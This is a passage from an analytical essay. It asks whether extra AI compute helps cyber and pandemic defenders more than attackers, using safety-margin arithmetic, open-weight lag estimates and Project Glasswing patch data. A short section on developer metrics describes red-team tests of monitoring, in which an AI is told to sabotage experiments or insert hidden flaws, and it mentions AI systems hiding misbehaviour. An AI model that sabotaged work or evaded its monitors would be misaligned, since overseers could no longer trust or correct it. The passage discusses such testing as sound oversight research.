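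Fear of retaliation is a poor substitute for defence once small groups have weapons of mass destruction. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, point out that suicide terrorists don't care about retaliation, so defenders would have to block each kind of attack. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to be able to halt advanced AI development. They call defence against every such weapon "a very strong requirement" and doubt it can be met. They also expect defence to fail if AI systems are hard to align with people's intentions.

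Their main example is biological weapons, and they don't estimate how large the gap between attack and defence would be. They accept that defensive acceleration could avoid some risks, and that controls on the supply chains of dangerous technologies would make it more promising. Most of their case is a judgment about technologies that don't exist yet, but it is hard to dismiss because a defence that works for software would do little to protect people in a pandemic.

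Building AI compute early is better than building it late if it lowers total risk, even when defence doesn't work in every domain. But in any domain where defence fails however fast progress is, building early brings the threat forward without adding protection, so the gains in other domains have to be large enough to make up for it.

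## How to measure differential acceleration

If a hospital finishes installing a defence in March and criminals can first use the matching attack in June, the hospital has three months to spare. The safety margin is the date a threat becomes widely usable minus the date protection against it is in place. With *W* for the first date and *P* for the second, the margin is

$$M=W-P$$

A positive margin means that protection arrives first. A margin of minus three months means that people spend three months exposed.

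Extra compute can move both dates. If a buildout brings the threat forward by *a* months and protection forward by *d* months, the new margin is

$$M'=(W-a)-(P-d)=M+(d-a)$$

Differential acceleration is *d* − *a*, the amount that building early adds to the old margin. Building early widens the margin only if *d* is larger than *a*.

Suppose a threat would become widely usable in January 2030 and the defence against it would be in place in July 2029, a margin of six months. If a compute buildout brings the threat forward by six months, to July 2029, and the defence forward by one, to June, the margin shrinks to one month. Defenders can truthfully report that the new chips helped them, but they have lost five months of margin. If they had started with a margin of three months, people would be exposed to the threat for two months before the defence was in place.

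The starting margin therefore matters as much as the change, and losing five months from a three-year margin may do little harm. IFP calls domains "offence-dominant" when people can't develop or deploy defences in time, which in these terms means a negative margin.

Comparing dates avoids the need for an agreed scale of strength. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) define a capability–control gap as what AI systems can do minus people's capacity to understand and restrain them. They warn that neither quantity has an agreed scale, so the subtraction is only conceptual shorthand. Dates can always be subtracted, but the result depends on how the two events are defined. For example, protection might count as in place when half of all hospitals have it or when 95% do, and those dates could be a year apart.

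### What defenders are waiting for

The threat's date is *F* + *T*, where *F* is the date a leading developer first has the capability and *T* is the access lag. A buildout can bring the threat forward by making *F* earlier, shortening *T*, or both.

Protection sometimes moves with *F*. If defenders can't start until the leading developer has the new model, and then need *H* months of work, protection is in place at *F* + *H*. The margin becomes

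$$M=(F+T)-(F+H)=T-H$$

*F* cancels out, so an earlier breakthrough changes the margin only if the access lag or the defenders' working time also changes. The hospitals that needed nine months to install patches were therefore still three months late when AI progress sped up.

Other defences follow schedules that don't depend on when a model arrives. If a water company is replacing control computers that are too old to run repaired software, and will finish in 2030, an earlier model brings the threat forward without making the replacement finish sooner. Most defences are probably a mixture, so anyone estimating *d* needs to know what each step depends on.

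### Why compute often speeds up protection only slightly

In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out that adding processors to a computer speeds up only the part of the work that can use them. If *p* is that part's share of the total time, and it becomes *k* times faster, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-p)+\dfrac{p}{k}}$$

This is Amdahl's law, which applies to any chain of steps, including a defence. If compute-bound steps take 20% of the time and become ten times faster, the whole chain becomes 1/(0.8 + 0.02), or about 1.22, times faster. Infinitely fast computing would raise this only to 1.25.

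For a defence that takes 20 months, the compute-bound part lasts four months. The other 16 might be spent testing repairs on real equipment, getting approval and installing them. Making the compute-bound part ten times faster would save 3.6 months, but a single buildout is unlikely to give defenders ten times the compute. If it gives them 50% more, the four months shrink to about 2.7, so *d* is about 1.3 months. Cutting the other 16 months by a tenth would save more, at 1.6 months.

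Even these savings depend on the steps coming one after another. If engineers are building a vaccine factory while AI designs the vaccine, and the factory takes longer, a faster design saves no time. Faster work on one step can also create a queue at the next. Reviewers who can check 100 reported flaws a month will fall further behind every month if AI starts sending them 300.

The best objection to using Amdahl's law here is that compute could change the chain itself. Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026) reports that experts expect AI tools eventually to write code without security flaws, which would leave far fewer repairs to install. Amdahl's law doesn't limit that kind of gain. But the same experts expect attackers to automate first, with a gap of two to three years before defenders see much benefit.

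The law limits attackers as well, though they often have less to wait for. A researcher at the security firm Dream told Axios that an attacker had built a working exploit (a program that uses a flaw to break in) nine hours after the flaw became public. Most organisations wouldn't yet have met to approve the patch. Making this attacker ten times faster would save only about eight hours. For attacks like this, most of *a* has to come from capabilities becoming available sooner, because little time can be saved in using them.

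### The access lag

The access lag is the easiest part of the margin to measure, because models have release dates and researchers can give them all the same tests. Most estimates compare closed models, which people can use only through the developer, with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

Epoch AI's main estimate for hacking, from Lee and Barry (2026) in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, uses an index that combines scores from several cybersecurity tests. The best open-weight model as of October, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese developer Z.ai, scored 160. That put it about six to seven months behind the closed frontier, since GPT-5.4, released in March, had scored 157 and GPT-5.5, released in April, had scored 162. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the leading closed models had reached 171 by October, but they caution that some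 scores come from only a few tests.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had tested the previous version, GLM-5.2, which came out in June. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts it four months behind the frontier on short tasks that each require a particular hacking skill, and nearly seven months behind on longer attacks against simulated company networks. One of these attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tested GLM-5.2 and found it about level with a model released in February on cyber tasks and with one released in December overall.

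| Source | Type of test | Approximate lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General capability | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability | 4 months |
| CAISI | General capability | 6 months |
| CAISI | Cyber | 4 months |
| AISI | Short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | Attacks on simulated networks | Just under 7 months |
| Lee and Barry | Cyber index | 6–7 months |

Epoch AI estimates that open models are further behind the frontier on cyber than in general, while CAISI estimates the reverse. The difference may come partly from testing different models at different times, and partly from the end date researchers use. A lag measured to the present grows by a month every month until someone releases a better open model, whereas a lag measured to the open model's release date stays fixed. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and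 colleagues (2026) count five months from Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview, the first model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish on its own, to an open model with strong abilities of the same kind. On Epoch AI's index, however, GLM-5.3 is five points below Mythos Preview.

A disagreement of two or three months is large here, because under the Whitfill equations a lasting doubling of frontier developers' compute brings capabilities forward by only about three months at the current pace. A smaller buildout could easily change the access lag by less than researchers can detect.

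Still, open models' lag behind closed models on cyber tasks seems to have shortened. AISI measured a lag of six to ten months for open models released from January to September 2025, and four to seven months in mid-2026. It warned that this didn't show whether open models would soon match the big jump that closed models made in April. GLM-5.3 has since come close to matching it. If compute caused part of the shortening, that part belongs in *a*, but the tests can't separate the effect of compute from the effects of better algorithms or of developers learning from one another's models.

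The published lags also start too late. They count from a closed model's release, but the developer may have had the model for months before that. Defenders gain nothing from this extra time unless the developer lets them use the model or warns them. Many attackers also need hardware that can run the model they download. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a finding from August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics chip match frontier performance within a year, so a criminal with only a home computer may have to wait longer than one who can rent a server.

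Price can matter as much as the lag. At advertised prices, one long run on AISI's simulated networks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model didn't get as far, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for the price of one Claude run.

### Repairs and exploits

In software, researchers can compare the time from discovering a flaw to installing a fix with the time until somebody exploits it. Published figures suggest that attackers are faster. IT Brew's *By the numbers* reports that organisations took a median of 43 days to patch flaws that attackers were known to be using, while Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* estimates that attacks began, on average, seven days before the patch came out.

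Subtracting one figure from the other doesn't give the safety margin, because one is a median, the other is an average, and they cover different sets of flaws. Both figures also count only exploited flaws, so they exclude any flaw that AI finds and a company repairs before attackers notice it. AI could remove thousands of flaws this way without improving either figure. A better measure would cover every discovered flaw and record when the fix reached most machines and when the first attack, if any, occurred.

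The figures also arrive late. CPO Magazine notes that the patching data end in October 2025, so they can't show the effect of this year's models.

### Trials, compute shares and surveys

Trials can measure how much AI helps attackers and defenders. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes comparing people working alone, people working with AI, and AI working alone on the same research tasks. The aim is to learn how far AI can automate its own development, but the design also works for attack and defence. Researchers could randomly assign teams to break into a test network or protect one, with or without AI. If AI makes the attackers three times as fast and the defenders only twice as fast, it favours attack on those tasks.

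That result would show the effect of having AI at all. To learn what a buildout adds, researchers would also have to vary the compute, for example by giving some teams $100 of inference and others $10,000. If a defensive tool does just as well on the small budget, it is not a reason to build another data centre.

Such trials are expensive, and their results depend on the participants' skill and the choice of tasks. People's performance also varies more than software's, which makes trials hard to compare from year to year. Few organisations could run a trial long enough to include installation, so trials mostly measure the steps that compute already speeds up.

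The share of compute spent on defence is easier to measure, because developers already track how they use their chips. Chan and colleagues propose that companies report how they divide compute among the stages of training, evaluation, experiments, internal use and customers. None of these categories isolates defence, so a company would have to classify individual jobs, and it might count a model that finds software flaws as either a security project or a general improvement in coding.

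The share of existing compute used for defence can also mislead. If a developer uses 10% of its current compute for defence but plans to use only 2% of a new site's, the 2% figure is the one that describes the effect of building the site. Compute is also an input, so a safety team that finds a method needing half as many chips would halve its share while doing the same work.

### Inside the companies

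The other metrics among the 14 in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* concern AI developers themselves. Chan and colleagues consider two of these the easiest ways to compare safety research with research that makes models more capable: AI's test scores on both kinds of research task, and a regular survey in which safety and pretraining teams report how much faster AI makes their work. However, existing tests mostly cover software engineering, and people often misjudge how much a tool speeds them up. Chan and colleagues also think safety research may be harder to accelerate because its results are harder to measure, particularly if AI systems hide misbehaviour.

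Two more metrics help estimate *a*. One is how much less compute developers need each year to reach a given level of performance. The other is compute's share of R&D spending, which should rise as AI takes over work from people but also rises when chips become more expensive.

The most direct way to measure protection against a developer's own AI is to test the monitoring that the company actually uses. Researchers instruct an AI to sabotage experiments or insert hidden flaws, and count how often the monitoring catches it. This measures the protection in place more closely than a safety benchmark score does. The test doesn't show whether an AI would attempt sabotage without instructions, so companies would also need to record real incidents and how they detected each one. Those records would still leave out any incidents that the monitoring missed.

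Most of these metrics measure automation that has already happened. Chan and colleagues also warn that AI could automate nearly all research tasks while one human step still limits the overall pace, and that removing this step could cause a sudden acceleration with hardly any change in the metrics. By Amdahl's law, research becomes 20 times faster if AI does 95% of the work instantly, and 100 times faster if it does 99%. A dashboard tracking the share of work automated would show a rise of only four percentage points during this fivefold acceleration.

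The metrics don't cover the cybersecurity of power and water companies, or how quickly regulators adapt. Both may determine when protection is in place, but a developer can't measure them without outside help.

### The obstacles

The biggest obstacle is that researchers can't observe when a threat would have spread, or when protection would have been in place, without the buildout, even if they eventually observe the actual dates. Comparing periods before and after a large site opens doesn't solve this, because algorithms, staff and rival developers change at the same time. Small changes are especially hard to detect. Lifland estimated that Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay made a difference of two or three days, which is far less than the uncertainty in any measure of the access lag.

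A government could get closer by giving extra compute to randomly chosen hospital groups and comparing their progress with the others'. This would give a decent estimate of part of *d* but wouldn't measure *a*, because chips given to a few hospitals don't make the frontier model or the attackers' copy of it arrive sooner.

Tools that serve both sides cause a different problem, because the same skill brings both dates forward. Working with Mozilla, Anthropic used its model Claude Opus 4.6 to find 22 flaws in the Firefox browser in two weeks, and Mozilla then sent repairs to hundreds of millions of users. A repair can also bring both dates forward, because a model can work out from it what the flaw was. When Anthropic gave 18 recent Firefox patches to Mythos Preview, the model built working exploits from eight of them this way. Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Open-weight AI models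 can exploit the patch gap*, got similar results from the freely available GLM-5.3, using fixes that were public but hadn't yet reached users. This cost about $1,000 for each Firefox release the model broke into.

Mozilla ordinarily keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after releasing a fix, to protect people who are slow to update, according to its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026). A report that helps defenders fix a bug can also help attackers exploit it, so researchers can't sort AI tools into defensive and offensive ones and count each group. They have to record what people did with the tools, and in what order.

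Benchmarks mostly measure whether a model can find a flaw, write an exploit or propose a repair. They don't measure whether repairs get installed, so they could overstate the protection AI provides. They could also overstate the threat, because they don't always represent a realistic attack. AISI's simulated networks, for example, have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a high score doesn't show that a model could break into a well-guarded company.

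Averages hide the weakest targets. Suppose 90 hospitals install a defence in 10 days and another 10 take 200 days, for an average of 29. If attackers need 30 days to get the matching tool, the defence arrives one day ahead on average, even though ten hospitals are each exposed for 170 days.

Now let a buildout cut the installation time at the 90 fast hospitals to two days, and bring the threat forward by five days:

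| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to install | 29 days | 21.8 days |
| Threat arrives | Day 30 | Day 25 |
| Average margin | +1 day | +3.2 days |
| Margin at the ten slowest hospitals | −170 days | −175 days |

Average differential acceleration is positive, at 2.2 days, but the only hospitals that were exposed to begin with are now exposed for longer. Attackers can choose their targets, so the bottom row is probably the better guide to the harm.

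### What to record

A credible measurement programme would start with a few specific threats and record the following for each:

- what an attacker must be able to do for the threat to count as widely usable, and what share of hospitals, water companies or people must have the defence for it to count as in place
- forecasts of both dates with and without the proposed compute, made before anyone approves the site
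- when a developer first had the capability internally, when it first gave anyone else access, and when a model with the same capability became free to download
- when each defensive step started and finished, and whether it was waiting for chips, staff, approval or equipment
- progress among the slowest tenth of defenders as well as the average
- what the owners and customers of new chips used them for
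- results from matched attack and defence trials at several compute budgets

Developers already have much of the information about models and chips. IFP wants them to publish a breakdown of their compute use and the difference in capability between their internal and public models, though it doesn't want the law to require this. Chan and colleagues suggest that developers report the more sensitive figures to governments confidentially, perhaps combined across the industry. They also want outside organisations to check the numbers, since a company that fears government intervention could understate how much of its research is done by AI.

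People need to make the forecasts when they approve a data centre. By the time it opens, they will know more about AI, so they can no longer give an unbiased estimate of what they would have expected without the data centre.

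## Software security and early access for defenders

The safety argument should succeed most easily in software, because much of the defence is digital. An AI model can find a flaw, write a repair and test it, all inside a data centre, and anyone can then copy the repair at almost no cost. If extra compute can bring defensive tools forward (premise 2) and get protection in place before the threat spreads (premise 3) in any field, it should do so in this one. The best-documented test so far began in April 2026, when Anthropic gave only selected defenders access to a model with exceptional hacking skills.

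### Fifty organisations with a head start

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April. In testing, the model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws across every major operating system and web browser, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Anthropic thought a general release would help attackers too much, so it offered the model to a limited group through a programme called Project Glasswing. Constellation Research's *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing, Claude Mythos Preview in AI cybersecurity push* (2026) lists Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the first partners. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic also committed up to $100 million in usage credits.

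About 50 organisations had access to the model at first. Most of them make software or run services that many others depend on, so repairing one organisation's product could protect millions of users. On the day of the announcement, a few unauthorised people in a private online forum also gained access to the model.

In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026), Anthropic estimated that many other AI developers would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months and could release them without protections against misuse. Defenders therefore had perhaps that long to find the most dangerous flaws, fix them and get the fixes installed.

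### Ten thousand serious flaws in a month

After about a month, the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical in severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare, which carries a large part of the internet's traffic, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them high or critical. Several partners said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 two versions earlier.

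This is good evidence that better models speed up the discovery of flaws. It is weaker evidence about compute, since Mythos Preview also benefited from better algorithms, and Anthropic hasn't said how much later the model would have arrived with fewer chips.

Some security experts doubt that Mythos Preview was as special as Anthropic suggested. Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, denied that it was better at finding flaws than other models, and objected that Anthropic wouldn't release the details needed to check its results. Anthropic agrees that publicly available models can already find many flaws, though it says they miss the most sophisticated ones. If Schneier is right, defenders could have done much of this work without special access, but attackers could have done it too.

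### From report to repair

Anthropic also used its models to search for flaws in open-source software, which anyone can read and reuse. Much of the internet runs on this software, and volunteers often maintain it. Anthropic sends some findings first to one of six outside security firms, which reproduces the flaw, judges how serious it is and writes a report for the maintainers. It sends others straight to the maintainers, sometimes at their request. The maintainers then have to write and release a fix.

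Anthropic counts the flaws at each stage on a public dashboard. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, copied its early totals to a security mailing list, and Anthropic (2026) gives the totals for November:

| Open-source flaws | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates found by AI | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
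| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The two figures in the first row aren't quite comparable, because the May figure covers only Mythos Preview and the November figure covers all Claude models. The other rows show that the share of reported flaws that maintainers had patched rose from 6% in May to 12% in November, but the number of reported flaws without a patch tripled.

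Between the two dates, maintainers received about 149 reports and released about 23 patches each week. At that rate, they would need almost four years to clear the backlog, even if Anthropic sent no more reports. By November, outside firms had reviewed only 6,376 of the candidates and confirmed 6,009 as real flaws. As many as 4,100 of those confirmed flaws had apparently not reached a maintainer yet.

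In May, Anthropic said that a high or critical flaw took two weeks on average to patch. That average can only include patched flaws, and maintainers had patched just 75 of the 530 such flaws that Anthropic had reported by then. The number was low partly because the programme was young and maintainers normally get 90 days before anyone publishes a flaw. Anthropic also thought it was missing some patches that maintainers had released without an announcement. But several maintainers told the company that they were badly overstretched, and some asked it to send reports more slowly.

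The backlog may be less dangerous than it looks. Maintainers had received 3,225 of the November reports without an outside check, so some will be false alarms. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the download tool curl, received five findings from Mythos Preview, and only one was a security flaw. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared severity ratings about five months into the programme. Claude had rated 91.5% of the flaws high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3% of the same flaws.

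Garrity also found that Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 patched flaws when the detailed ledger behind it showed only 202. The totals in the table could therefore be wrong by a large factor, but an error of that size would still leave a backlog of unpatched flaws.

Eighteen of the flaws in the ledger already had a patch when Anthropic reported them. In a similar case, the security firm AISLE found and repaired a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL well before Anthropic's report, according to VulnCheck. Different searchers do find the same flaws. This overlap makes defenders' searches more useful, because a repair is more likely to remove a flaw that an attacker would have found. But it also increases the danger of each week that a confirmed flaw waits in a queue.

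Companies that repair their own code have moved much faster than open-source maintainers. Anthropic's product Claude Security scans a customer's code and suggests repairs. In its first three weeks, customers used it with Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, to patch more than 2,100 flaws. That is over three times as many as open-source maintainers had patched on the dashboard by November. A company can approve a change to its own code the same day, whereas someone reporting a flaw to an open-source project has to persuade a volunteer to spend time on it. The comparison isn't exact, since the flaws in the two groups may differ in difficulty and severity.

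### Whether a shortage of chips kept defenders out

If defenders had to wait for Mythos Preview because Anthropic had too few chips, that would be the most direct evidence yet for the buildout argument. Several news reports around the start of May suggested this had happened. Anthropic wanted to give about 70 more organisations access, for a total of about 120, and the White House objected. Officials feared misuse and doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve 120 organisations without slowing the model down for government users, which included the National Security Agency.

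White House AI adviser David Sacks and other officials believed that Anthropic had less compute than its competitors, according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*. Anthropic had signed new compute deals with Amazon, Google and Broadcom, but the capacity would take time to arrive.

An Anthropic spokesperson denied that there was a shortage, saying "Compute is not a constraint" in a statement quoted in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). The company had an obvious reason to reassure its customers, but it also had a reason to admit to a shortage, because it was considering a huge fundraising round, partly to pay for infrastructure to run Mythos at scale.

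Later events support Anthropic's version. On 2 June, about a month after the dispute, Anthropic extended the programme to roughly 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare providers. That was twice as many as the White House had objected to. A data centre takes longer than a month to build, so Anthropic may have received some of the capacity it had already ordered, moved chips from other work, or given each partner less. It hasn't published enough about partners' usage to tell which. If a shortage delayed the expansion, the delay was short.

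Extra chips would not have removed the other limits, which were easier to see. Each new partner had to meet Anthropic's security requirements, and the White House separately objected over concerns about misuse. Anthropic was also holding back a general release because it lacked safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse of such a model and knew of no other developer that had them. The US government later issued an export-control directive to suspend all access to two newer Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

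Compute could matter more if many more defenders had access. Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced cyber tools. If 300,000 of them each used $10,000 worth of inference a year, the total would be $3 billion, or about 0.4% of what Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta plan to spend on capital goods in 2026. Even if the total were ten times higher, developers could probably find the capacity by giving defenders priority on existing chips.

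So the episode shows that officials worried about a shortage, but it gives little reason to think that a shortage kept many defenders from getting the model for long. That would have been harmful, because lack of access holds back a water company or software vendor that can repair its own code, though it isn't what holds back an overloaded volunteer.

### How long the lead lasted

Attackers' tools were improving at the same time. Britain's AISI estimates a time horizon as METR does, but for hacking tasks and at 80% reliability. In November 2025 it estimated that this horizon was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then both did much better than either trend predicted, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*.

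If the length of hacking tasks that AI can complete doubles every 4.7 months, a developer with a six-month lead can complete tasks about 2.4 times as long as those its follower can complete. At the older rate, they would be 1.7 times as long. In both cases, defenders get only six months to install anything.

AISI's trend has wide error bars. The longest tasks in the test take 12 hours, only six take eight hours or more, and the newest models completed nearly all of them. AISI also limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the chunks of text that a model reads and writes. Without this limit, the models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a time horizon. On its simulated company networks, AISI allows up to 100 million tokens, and it thinks more would help. Anyone who can pay for more inference compute can therefore get more hacking ability from a model.

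Breaking into a network with AI doesn't cost much. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported results on the institute's hardest simulated network. Unlike earlier networks, it had no way in planted by the testers. AISI had spent five months building it, and the models solved it the first time the institute used it. Both got in on every completed run, while the slightly older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026).

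AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and the network had no security staff to notice an intruder. The testers also gave the models more internal access at the start than they had intended. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which helped design the test, warned against reading it as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. But it thought the newest models might be able to break into some British company networks, especially those that don't meet basic security standards.

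The price matters to the buildout argument because, at $168 per success, an attacker with $10,000 can already afford about 60 successes. Cheaper computing would allow more, but an attacker who can make money from a single break-in doesn't need the price to fall. Such an attacker still needs a model without safeguards, which open-weight models provide after the access lag.

That lag turned out to be at the short end of Anthropic's estimate, or shorter. An open-weight model with strong skills of the same kind appeared five months after the announcement of Mythos Preview. Another, Kimi K3.1 Pro, followed in November. It performs about as well as Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic's stronger model from June, on three new simulated networks, according to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic's prediction was about many companies having such models, so two open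 models don't strictly refute it. But one model that anybody can download is enough to end a hospital's head start. RUSI, a British defence think tank, had expected something like this, describing Mythos as part of a "capability class" that was likely to spread, not as a single model that someone could contain.

Writing a patch took two weeks on average, and organisations took a median of 43 days to install patches for flaws under attack. A flaw fixed at that speed took about two months, which left three months of the five-month head start. But most of the open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported still had no patch in November, so the head start ran out before they were fixed.

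### The rise in attacks in autumn 2026

For much of the year, defenders seemed to be doing well. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that in September software makers were releasing patches at record rates and nobody had seen a comparable rise in attacks. In October, Linux kernel maintainers alone patched over 1,000 flaws. At the start of November, experts still hadn't seen exploitation rise to match the number of flaws being discovered. However, Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents within months (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

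On 24 November the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI, with organisations in several sectors reporting incidents. The attackers combined cheap open models, or illegally resold access to closed ones, with software that lets AI agents carry out an attack. Security professionals originally developed such software to test their own defences. Attackers reportedly used one of these tools against the European Commission in October, and the FBI warned that both criminals and state-backed groups were using it (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*).

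The attackers weren't using the kind of flaw that Project Glasswing was set up to find, so the rise in AI-assisted attacks may not count against early access, even though it began about five months after the launch of Mythos Preview. The NCSC said none of the weaknesses were new. They were things like a forgotten password key, which a person might have overlooked for years but an AI agent can find in minutes. This probably also explains why officials saw a rise in AI-assisted attacks in the same month that experts saw no surge in the exploitation of newly found flaws.

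Repairing thousands of obscure flaws would have stopped few of the autumn attacks, so the attacks aren't evidence that early access failed. But they show that finding flaws was the wrong thing to measure for many organisations, because a company can install every patch from Project Glasswing and still leave an access key where an intruder will find it.

It is also hard to tell from the figures how much of the rise comes from compute. The NCSC published no count of attacks in its warning, and organisations may now be better at recognising AI-assisted ones. Attackers were running cheap existing models on rented chips. A smaller buildout would have delayed those models, but no agency has tried to estimate by how much.

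### Why software favours repair

A software company has to write a repair only once, while a vaccine factory has to make a dose for every person. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library that billions of devices use. The flaw could have let criminals impersonate a bank's website. The maintainers have since repaired it, and everyone who installs the update gets the same protection.

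AI can increasingly write the repairs too. Many Glasswing partners use Mythos Preview to write patches and to check new code before they release it. Over time, checking new code could matter more than clearing the backlog, because customers don't have to install a patch for a flaw that was fixed before release. AI can also translate old programs into modern languages that rule out some of the most common kinds of flaw. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, defenders eventually win if they can find and remove flaws faster than programmers add them.

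AI helps defenders with more than software flaws. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* describes three uses: strengthening systems before an attack, detecting and investigating attacks, and automating the response. At one partner bank, Mythos Preview helped staff catch a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after someone had broken into a customer's email.

Ordinary defences still work. The NCSC thinks established good practice would have prevented nearly everything it has seen. The attackers' AI agents also make a lot of noise on a network, so anyone who is looking can easily detect them, although future tools may be quieter. None of this requires a frontier model, and an organisation can turn on two-step login for its staff without any AI chips.

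### Old machines and missing staff

Defenders can't hand over their work to AI as freely as attackers can. Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, gives two reasons. An attacker's AI gets immediate feedback on whether an attempt worked, but there is often no clear sign that a defensive change has worked. And a failed attack does the attacker little harm, while a bad patch can shut down the system it was meant to protect. He adds that a company's board may see little difference between an outage caused by an attack and one caused by a bad patch.

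A person therefore has to weigh each change and take responsibility for it. The NCSC is building its own system of AI agents, Cyber Shield, to find and fix weaknesses in government networks and critical infrastructure, but Chismon says nobody can yet rely on autonomous agents for defence. The agency now wants organisations to patch internet-facing systems within hours. Those that normally spend weeks testing a patch will have to either stay exposed while they test or accept a greater risk that the patch breaks something.

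Some systems can't be patched because the manufacturer has stopped supporting them. The NCSC advises owners to replace them or take them off the internet, and to assume until then that someone may already have broken in. According to the NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026), "tech on the cheap" has left British organisations exposed to AI that can find weaknesses they have had for years. A small hospital that lacks the money for new equipment, or someone to install it, would still lack them with a better AI model.

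In an earlier assessment, the NCSC expected a divide by 2027 between systems that keep pace with AI-enabled threats and a large proportion that don't. Events in 2026 fit that forecast well. Cloudflare and Mozilla got early access and had engineers ready to use it, while many of the organisations in the NCSC's incident reports had apparently not taken basic security measures. Faster AI progress could help organisations like Cloudflare and Mozilla while harming those that are less prepared.

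### Which steps more chips would have sped up

A larger buildout before April 2026 would have helped most with the step that already had a surplus:

| Step | Effect of more compute |
|---|---|
| Finding flaws | Large, but most candidates already lacked a review |
| Confirming that a flaw is real | Moderate, if maintainers trust AI's checks |
| Writing a repair | Moderate to large |
| Reviewing and releasing the repair | Small while volunteers have to approve it |
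| Testing and installing it | Small |
| Replacing old equipment | None |

The safety margin depends on all of these steps. For a rough estimate, suppose a buildout permanently raises frontier developers' compute for research and development by 10%. At the current pace, that brings dangerous capabilities forward by about 13 days. If the access lag stays the same, attackers also get them about 13 days sooner.

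A well-staffed company with early access can start work 13 days sooner because it gets the model sooner. If repair and installation take about two months, and ten days of that depend on compute, then 10% more compute saves the company about one more day and widens its margin by the same amount.

An open-source project gains less if its maintainers are already busy with old reports. A new report that arrives 13 days sooner then waits 13 days longer, unless it is serious enough to go to the front of the queue, so the project's margin shrinks by up to 13 days. An organisation waiting for a budget to replace its old equipment loses the full 13 days of margin, because its schedule doesn't depend on AI.

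| Defender | Protection arrives sooner by | Change in margin |
|---|---|---|
| Well-staffed company with early access | 14 days | +1 day |
| Volunteer project with a backlog | 0–13 days | −13 to 0 days |
| Organisation with equipment it can't patch | 0 days | −13 days |

Overall, the change in margin for software is probably slightly negative, though this is a judgement based on rough assumptions. The judgement gives extra weight to the slowest defenders because attackers can choose whom to attack. Someone who cares mainly about widely used systems, such as browsers and phones, could reasonably put the change at zero or slightly above, since the companies behind those systems have the staff to benefit.

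The answer would change if more of the repair process depended on compute. This could happen if AI confirmed flaws and wrote and tested patches so reliably that maintainers released them without a long review and devices installed them automatically. Most of the two months would then depend on compute, and 10% more compute would save a well-run defender about five days instead of one. Volunteer projects would also start to benefit, because they could clear their queues. Chismon's objection applies to the shorter review and automatic installation, because someone still has to accept the blame when a patch takes a hospital offline.

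## Pandemic defence and its physical steps

Premise 3, that protection is in place before the threat spreads, is harder to satisfy in biology than in software. Vaccination requires testing the vaccine on people, manufacturing the doses and injecting them, and extra chips do little to speed up any of these steps.

### Moderna's 341 days

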